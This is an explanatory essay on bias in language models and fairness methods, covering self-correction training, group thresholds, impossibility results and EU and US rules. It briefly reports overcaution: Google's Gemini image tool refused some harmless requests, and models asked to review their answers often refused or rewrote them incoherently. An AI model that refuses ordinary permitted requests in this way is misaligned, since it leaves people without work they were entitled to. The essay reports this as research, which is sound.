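Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that alignment teaches a model to state the unbiased answer but leaves the biased association "intact to drive its decisions". They compare such a model to a person who sincerely rejects prejudice but still acts on it.

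Much of the evidence covered so far supports them. Human feedback improved what models said about African Americans far more than how they reacted to dialect, and the sentence-pair scores that Yahia and colleagues measured barely changed in post-training. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares one model before and after preference training and reaches a similar conclusion about political leanings.

*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with about 45,000 prompts. The models were more willing to repeat flattering stereotypes than insulting ones. They refused 8.7% of prompts that asked which caste fitted a negative word such as "polluted", but only 1.0% of those with a positive word such as "pure". When they did answer, they almost always chose the stereotypical caste for both kinds of word. A model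 trained to avoid insults can therefore still favour high-status groups.

Their other main conclusion is that alignment suppresses stereotypes on obvious tests but leaves them in place on subtle ones. The results for GPT-5.4-mini don't fit this well, because it stereotyped more on the obvious test, even with refusals counted as unbiased. When the prompt openly asked it to choose between groups for a position or a resource, it refused 22.9% of the time and chose the stereotypical option every time it answered, so up to 77% of its responses were stereotyped. On sentence completion, a subtler test, it refused 1.6% of prompts, and 57.4% of its answers followed the stereotype.

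Other findings also count against the broader claim:

- The association does not always drive decisions. The aligned Llama model mostly avoided the stereotype once names made race clear, and in Abdullah X's study of Chilean surnames, strong associations with social status did not reliably predict how models scored applicants.
- Some biases in decisions run against the stereotype. Karvonen and Marks found that models preferred Black candidates and women.
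- Associations inside a model can change with the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to check an answer for stereotypes, the internal differences between groups shrank overall, although some grew.

The association may still be there, with a clear mention of race merely suppressing it, and Sun and colleagues offer a similar explanation. But if the suppression worked reliably in real use, the remaining association would matter much less. The claim is strongest as a warning about testing, since a model's answers to direct questions about race are weak evidence of how it will respond to a dialect. "Intact" goes too far, because alignment strengthened the association between "black" and negative words in Llama 3.

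### Instructions and self-correction

An instruction is the easiest correction to apply, because anyone who uses a model can add one, but it is also fragile. Karvonen and Marks found that an instruction not to discriminate no longer prevented bias once they made their hiring prompts more realistic. The wording of an instruction can also change the result. When Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 with two instructions that had the same meaning, it refused questions about intelligence after one and answered them after the other.

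Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to detect and correct a stereotype. *Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do this by making them continue from a biased first step, such as the claim that a chief executive must be dominant and that the male candidate is therefore the better choice.

The models showed signs of detecting the problem, such as writing "wait" or "but", in 11.8% to 32.6% of cases. Even then, they usually went on to justify the stereotype and gave the wrong answer. Counting such words is a rough test, since a model can write "but" for many reasons. The results still suggest that many models can flag a biased step without abandoning it.

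Feng and colleagues found that asking four models to review a finished answer lowered their average scores by 6.5 to 13.5 points across eight benchmarks, six on bias and two on general reasoning. Qwen3-8B's score on a toxicity test fell from 72.4 to 20.6. The models often refused to answer or rewrote their answers incoherently.

Their remedy is to train the model to correct itself, in three stages:

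1. The model learns from 10,000 BBQ questions with unbiased reasoning written by GPT-4o. It practises both answering directly and repairing a biased answer.
2. It learns to prefer an unbiased continuation over a biased one when both start with the same words. Because the training changes only what comes after the split, it does not penalise the sound reasoning before it.
3. It revises its own answers to 5,000 new questions, and trains on those where its conclusion stays the same through the last three attempts.

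The second stage also includes a term that stops the model from improving only on easy examples. For each of B examples, a margin r measures how much more the model has learned to favour the unbiased continuation. The fairness of the margins is:

fairness = (sum of r)² / (B × sum of r²)

Margins of 2 and 2 give 16 / (2 × 8) = 1, the highest possible value. Margins of 4 and 0 have the same average but give 16 / (2 × 16) = 0.5, so the training favours equal margins.

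The full method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 77.5 to 81.7. More than two thirds of this gain came from two of the eight benchmarks, one on credit decisions and one on school science, and the science test doesn't measure bias. When the researchers then asked the trained model to correct itself, the average rose only to 82.1, so most of the benefit came from better first answers.

A separate test used 1,000 BBQ questions without any forced bias. With training, the model's errors fell from 89 to 26. The share involving stereotyped reasoning fell from 29.2% to 23.1%, so stereotyped errors dropped from about 26 to 6. Most of the errors that disappeared had not involved stereotypes. Some of the gain probably came from practice with BBQ's format, since the model had trained on 10,000 of its questions.

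The best evidence that the model learned to correct itself comes from comparing it with a control model, which was trained on the same unbiased answers but had no practice in correcting biased ones. The control scored 78.3 when answering directly and 44.2 when asked to correct itself, while the model with practice scored 80.6 and 80.9. Training on good answers alone evidently doesn't teach a model to recognise when its own answer needs changing. Even with practice, the model openly revised a forced biased step in only 33.6% of BBQ cases, compared with 29.9% for the control.

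### Separate thresholds for each group

A developer can also leave the model as it is and change how its scores lead to decisions. Hardt and colleagues proposed choosing a different cut-off for each group to reach equal opportunity. Suppose a lender scores 400 applicants from two groups on a scale of 0 to 100. In each group, 100 would repay a loan and 100 would not.

| Score | Group A, would repay | Group A, would not | Group B, would repay | Group B, would not |
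|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 50 | 5 | 20 | 2 |
| 60–79 | 30 | 15 | 30 | 10 |
| 40–59 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 28 |
| 0–39 | 5 | 50 | 20 | 60 |

With a cut-off of 60 for everyone, the lender accepts 80% of the people in Group A who would repay and 50% of those in Group B, an equal opportunity gap of 30 percentage points. If the lender lowers Group B's cut-off to 40, it accepts 80% of the people who would repay in each group, and the gap disappears.

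But the lender also accepts 40% of the people in Group B who would not repay, compared with 20% in Group A. Those loans cost the lender money and can leave the borrowers in debt. Hardt and colleagues define a stricter standard, equalized odds, which requires the groups to have the same acceptance rate both among people who would repay and among people who would not. The lender could meet this standard while still accepting 80% of those who would repay only by deciding some of Group A's applications partly at random, until it accepted 40% of the people in Group A who would not repay. That would make decisions about Group A worse without improving decisions about Group B.

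Hardt and colleagues argue that equalized odds has the advantage of giving a lender a reason to collect better information about the group its score serves worst, because its results are only as good as its score for that group. A poor score then hurts the lender instead of the people it scores badly. They also prove that if the original score is the best possible prediction, adjusting it afterwards gives the best possible decisions under their standards. A lender with a good score therefore doesn't have to retrain the model.

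Choosing the cut-offs requires true outcomes, so if the recorded outcomes are biased, the cut-offs equalise the wrong rates. The lender must also know each applicant's group when it decides, which the law may not allow. New cut-offs can't improve how the score ranks applicants within a group, so in the example the score would still separate good from bad risks less well in Group B. They also don't help applicants who have no score.

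Equal rates also can't show why the scores differed. Hardt and colleagues describe one case in which a score relies on group membership and another in which it relies on wealth, which affects repayment and differs between the groups. Many people would object only to the first. But both can produce identical data on groups, scores and outcomes, so a test that uses only those data cannot distinguish the two cases.

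The table compares what each method requires and where it tends to fail.

| Method | What it needs | What it changes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | A group label for every training example, and correct outcomes | Potentially all of the model's parameters | Does little if the model memorises its training data, and reproduces wrong labels |
| Retraining the last layer | A small dataset balanced by group | The weight given to existing features | Cannot supply features that the model never learned |
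| Counterfactual fine-tuning | Pairs of texts that deserve the same response | The model's responses to each pair | Gains may not carry over to other uses, such as side-by-side comparison |
| Preference training | Many human comparisons of answers | Which answers the model favours | Absorbs biases that raters share, and can miss bias when the group is not obvious |
| Raising awareness of race | Access to the model's internals, or examples that make race explicit | How the model interprets ambiguous words | Can make answers less clear, and researchers have tested it on only one kind of ambiguity |
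| Instructions | Only a prompt | The current response | Depends on wording, and can fail in realistic settings |
| Training in self-correction | Examples of biased answers and their repairs | How the model reasons and revises | The model still seldom revises a biased step openly |
| Group thresholds | Scores, true outcomes and each person's group | Only the final decisions | Cannot improve a poor score, and can increase wrong acceptances |

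## What a corrected model should look like

Every correction method requires some idea of the right result. Counterfactual fine-tuning requires pairs of texts that should get the same response, and a lender that sets a separate threshold for each group has to decide which rates should match. A sceptic can conclude that correction only ever replaces one bias with another.

### The argument that a model can only be biased differently

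The sceptic's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To correct a model is to move it towards a target, meaning some account of how it should behave.
2. The plausible targets conflict, so a model that meets one misses the others.
3. No choice among the targets is neutral, since each favours some people or values over others.
4. Therefore a "corrected" model is only biased differently.

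Suppose users ask an image generator for 100 pictures of an engineer. The figures in the table are invented.

| Target | Women in the 100 pictures | Argument for it | Argument against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The historical record | 10 | It shows the past accurately | It carries past exclusion into the present |
| Today's population of engineers | 20 | It matches the world as it is | It makes a current inequality look normal |
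| Users' expectations | 30 | People get the pictures they had in mind | Those expectations may be stereotypes |
| Equal shares | 50 | Women and men are equally visible | It misrepresents the profession |

Each target also involves further choices that are easy to miss. For example, the share of engineers who are women differs between countries, so someone has to choose which country's figure to use.

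*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) describes how England's exam regulator, Ofqual, graded students when the pandemic prevented exams in 2020. Its algorithm fitted students' grades to their schools' past results. Strong students at schools with weak results received lower marks than they deserved, which disproportionately affected poorer and ethnic-minority students. After a public outcry, officials raised the marks to match teachers' predictions. This made the grades fairer but did not remove the inequalities behind the schools' results.

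### Recognising a fault without an ideal

People can recognise a fault without agreeing on an ideal, so it seems too strong to say that correction needs a target. If the image generator drew two women in 100 pictures, that would be too few under all four targets. Stories in which Ahmed is the struggling student 134 times and never the star would not meet any plausible target.

This agreement ends as the model improves. Once 25 of 100 pictures show women, matching the historical record or today's population would mean showing fewer, while matching users' expectations or showing equal shares would mean showing more. A developer can therefore remove gross faults without choosing a target, but needs one to know when to stop.

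### Missed cancers and other agreed errors

Targets for a corrected model do not always conflict. Suppose a skin classifier finds 90 of 100 cancers on light skin and 60 of 100 on dark skin. A biopsy shows who has cancer, and nobody wants the model to miss the other 40 cancers on dark skin. Ceccon and colleagues make a similar point about their datasets, which include chest X-rays and skin images. They call high true positive rates, the share of positive cases that a model finds, "unambiguously important" for countering harm to disadvantaged groups.

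The sceptic can reply that people agree on the direction of the correction but not on how many false alarms to accept for it. If the clinic lowers the classifier's threshold for dark skin, it might find 85 of the 100 cancers but send 20% of healthy patients for a biopsy instead of 5%. Doctors could reasonably disagree about whether that is worthwhile. In lending, even the direction is less certain, because accepting more people who would repay usually means accepting more who would not.

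Even with this reply, the argument fails as a general claim. If the developer trains the classifier on better images and it then finds more cancers with no more false alarms, the change is an improvement by every plausible target.

### Whether every choice of target is a bias

A developer who picks a target for a corrected model usually takes a side, but if "bias" means unjustified disadvantage, a developer with good reasons for the target isn't necessarily biased. A speed limit outside a school, for example, favours children over hurried drivers, but few people would call it biased, because there are good reasons for it. Picking a target is always biased only if "bias" means any choice that involves values, and in that sense the word is no longer a criticism.

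A developer can sometimes leave the choice to the user. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) mentions translation from Turkish, where "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor" and the software can offer both translations. This works less well for decisions, since an employer can't both hire and reject an applicant.

"Unbiased" is an incomplete description of a model. Developers who claim to have corrected a model should state the target they chose and defend it.

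### Why fair error rates can be impossible

Targets for a corrected model can conflict for mathematical reasons. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true, and that one followed from the other.

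Precision is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. The false positive rate is the share of people rated high risk among those who don't reoffend. In this example, each group has 1,000 people, with a precision and a true positive rate of 0.8.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share who reoffend) | 50% | 20% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 400 | 160 |
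| Everyone rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Chouldechova's formula gives the same result, where p is the base rate:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate

For Group A, this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For Group B, it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. The formula doesn't depend on how the program works, so a better-intentioned developer would face the same problem.

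To equalise the false positive rates at 20%, the program would have to rate 160 of Group B's non-reoffenders as high risk. If it still found 160 reoffenders, its precision for Group B would fall to 50%, and a judge would have reason to trust the rating less for that group. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some imbalance was unavoidable if the ratings were equally reliable for both groups.

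The harm depends on what courts do with the rating. Suppose a high-risk rating raises a sentence from 12 months to 36. People in Group A who would not have reoffended then serve an average of 3.6 months longer (0.15 × 24) than their counterparts in Group B. If a high-risk rating instead brings extra support, a false positive may benefit the person who receives it.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. They considered three conditions:

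- **Calibration.** Among people with a score of 0.3, for example, 30% of each group reoffend.
- **Balance for the positive class.** Reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class.** Non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.

Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. If reoffenders average x and non-reoffenders average y, then:

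p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, so y = (1 − x) × p / (1 − p)

y must equal 1 − x when the base rate is 50%, and a quarter of 1 − x when it is 20%. The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means perfect prediction. The only other case in which all three conditions can hold is when the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a program can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

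The result therefore leaves room for improvement. If precision and the true positive rate both rose to 0.98 in the example, the false positive rates would be 2% and 0.5%, so the gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to 1.5.

The base rates may also be wrong, since arrest records partly measure policing. A program could then meet a fairness condition calculated from those records while still treating one group unfairly.

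### Google's image generator in February 2024

In February 2024 Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that created pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over the tool's apparent refusal to depict white people. Google suspended the feature weeks after launch (Morris, 2024).

Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users come from all over the world and someone who asks for football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

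A varied group is a reasonable target for a picture of footballers, but the historical record is a better target for a picture of German soldiers in 1943. Google agreed with its critics on the second point. The case is good evidence against using one target for every request, but it doesn't show that all targets are equally arbitrary.

Raghavan suggests that the model should follow any description or historical setting in the request and otherwise show a range of people. This rule resolves the case of the soldiers but not harder ones. A request for "a technology founder in the 1990s" has a historical setting, but women and Black people also founded companies then, so the model still has to decide how often to show them.

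### The missing female animals

A developer can also try to avoid a stereotype by not mentioning gender. In *Neutrality Bites* (2026), Finkley, Li and Walsh of the University of Washington asked six language models to complete a story in which an animal says "I must go to the river" or names another destination. They used seven animals and four settings, collected 23,800 stories and classified each animal by its pronouns.

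| Source | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% |
| 1,327 people | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% |

Only 513 stories had a female main character. Neutral characters were almost always called "it" or "the bear", and only two stories used "they" for a single animal.

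Finkley and colleagues speculate that developers use neutrality as a guardrail against gender bias, and that this has nearly erased female characters. Walsh calls this "our hypothesis" in the University of Washington's summary. The researchers could see only the models' outputs and did not compare versions from before and after post-training.

Some of their results fit the hypothesis poorly. In stories set at a river, the models were more neutral than people about birds (98.7% against 64.2%) but less neutral about dogs (35.9% against 43.3%). A general guardrail should have affected both animals in the same direction. The paper's introduction also suggests that developers probably had not built guardrails for animal stories, although one designed for human characters could have carried over. The models may instead have picked up "it" from ordinary English writing about animals.

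The comparison with people is slightly unfair because people completed only stories set at a river. In that setting, the models made 2.8% of the animals female and 31.6% male. Both shares were lower than in people's stories, but the female share was only about a fifth as large. Of the animals with a gender, 92% were male in the models' stories and 75% in people's.

If the hypothesis is right, the developers aimed to avoid gendered words, which was easy to check, but missed the reason for avoiding them. Finkley and colleagues suggest distributing genders more equally while keeping some characters ambiguous. They don't give exact shares, but matching either an equal split between males and females or the answers people gave would require more female characters.

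### Differences that a fair model should notice

In both cases, the models ignored a difference that mattered. Wang and colleagues call the ability to recognise such differences "difference awareness". In two of their examples, a model that treats all groups identically would miss that the US military draft has applied to men but not women, and that a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Jewish candidates.

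The researchers reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. They then wrote eight new tests with 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. They used two scores:

DiffAware = correct answers to the "different" questions / all "different" questions

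CtxtAware = correct answers to the "different" questions / (those correct answers + "same" questions where the model wrongly picked a group)

Suppose a model correctly answers 600 of the 1,000 "different" questions and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the "same" questions. Its DiffAware score is 0.6, and its CtxtAware score is 600 / 800, or 0.75. A model that always says there is no difference scores 0 on DiffAware.

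Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better CtxtAware scores but not better DiffAware scores. Telling models to be unbiased lowered their DiffAware scores in nearly every case. For example, one model correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation, but changed its answer to "neither" when told to be fair.

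Four of the eight tests are descriptive and ask about facts such as laws or employment figures. The other four are normative and depend on values. One of these marks a model correct if it says that more effort should be made to recruit Black Americans into certain occupations where they are underrepresented. An opponent of affirmative action would reject that answer, so a low score on this test may reflect a disagreement rather than a mistake. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the tests whose values they share. The descriptive results are therefore stronger evidence that telling a model to be fair can make it less accurate.

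A later study, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), suggests that models may detect differences between groups but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. Zhang, Wang and colleagues first asked a model whether the situation justified treating groups differently, then asked for its answer. Across ten models and four tests, this two-step prompt had the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 comparisons.

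The researchers used only the normative tests, so they didn't show that the prompt makes models more accurate about facts. When they gave models the correct answer to the first step, the final decision did not always improve. DiffAware also rewards a model for drawing distinctions but doesn't penalise it for drawing unnecessary ones. Wang and colleagues had found that prompts encouraging awareness could raise DiffAware and lower CtxtAware.

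### Bias-preserving and bias-transforming measures

The fairness measure a developer uses to test a decision system also implies a target for that system. Wachter and colleagues call a measure bias-preserving if a model that perfectly reproduced its labels would always pass, and bias-transforming if such a model could fail.

In the earlier example, managers approved 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 equally qualified women. A model that copies every decision accepts everyone recorded as deserving, so its equal opportunity gap is zero. But it accepts 60% of the men and 30% of the women, a demographic parity gap of 30 percentage points. Equal opportunity is therefore bias-preserving, while demographic parity is bias-transforming. Wachter and colleagues classified 13 of the 20 measures in a 2018 review as bias-preserving, although two of these qualify only if a model can predict perfectly without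 using the protected characteristic.

Calibration and equal error rates are also bias-preserving, so the impossibility result is about conflicts between bias-preserving criteria. Perfect prediction would remove those conflicts but not the one with demographic parity, because a model that perfectly reproduced the managers' decisions would still reject qualified women.

Wachter and colleagues argue that EU non-discrimination law aims to reduce existing inequality as well as prevent new discrimination. In their view, a company that uses a bias-preserving measure to make decisions about people may have to justify the disparities it carries forward. They recommend bias-transforming measures, which require an explicit decision about which differences to keep. This is a legal argument by academics, not a court ruling.

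They also accept that a bias-transforming measure can do harm, for example if a lender enforces demographic parity by lending to people who can't repay. Demographic parity would also make no sense for the skin classifier, because skin cancer is more common among people with light skin. A bias-preserving measure is the better choice when the labels are accurate and the decision should depend on them, as with biopsy results, but a poor choice when the labels are the managers' opinions.

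### EU rules on finding and correcting bias

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to detect, prevent and correct biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The act does not specify a fairness measure or an acceptable gap.

An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has postponed these duties. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates:

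- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in the act, which include hiring and credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover.

Listed systems already on the market before the December date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. A biased hiring model sold to private employers in 2026 could stay in use for years without meeting these requirements, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

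Tests for bias often require data on ethnicity, health or religion, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive. The AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose in exceptional cases. An amendment to the Act extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. It doesn't oblige the newly included organisations to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems can use the permission now to prepare for their later duties.

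*Article 4a*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the organisation to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The organisation must restrict access to the data it uses, protect it with measures such as replacing names with codes, and not pass it to anyone else. It must record why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

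These rules make a small, well-protected test set easier to justify than a large store of sensitive records for training. The deletion rule could make follow-up tests harder, because a developer who later updates the model may have to collect the data again.

### The US order on ideological neutrality

The United States has set a different kind of target for the language models that federal agencies buy. President Trump's executive order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only those that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Under the second, ideological neutrality, developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see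 them.

The order applies to government purchases, so it does not ban private companies from selling or using other models. It is also separate from the administration's retreat from disparate-impact enforcement.

The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, which the truth-seeking principle clearly rules out. The neutrality principle is harder to apply when a user asks for a story about a nurse and doesn't mention gender. The developer could follow employment figures, use equal shares of men and women, or leave the model's learned tendencies unchanged, and the principle doesn't specify which of these is neutral. Because the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, a developer selling to the government might avoid deliberate balancing and keep whatever the model learned from its training text, which is itself skewed.
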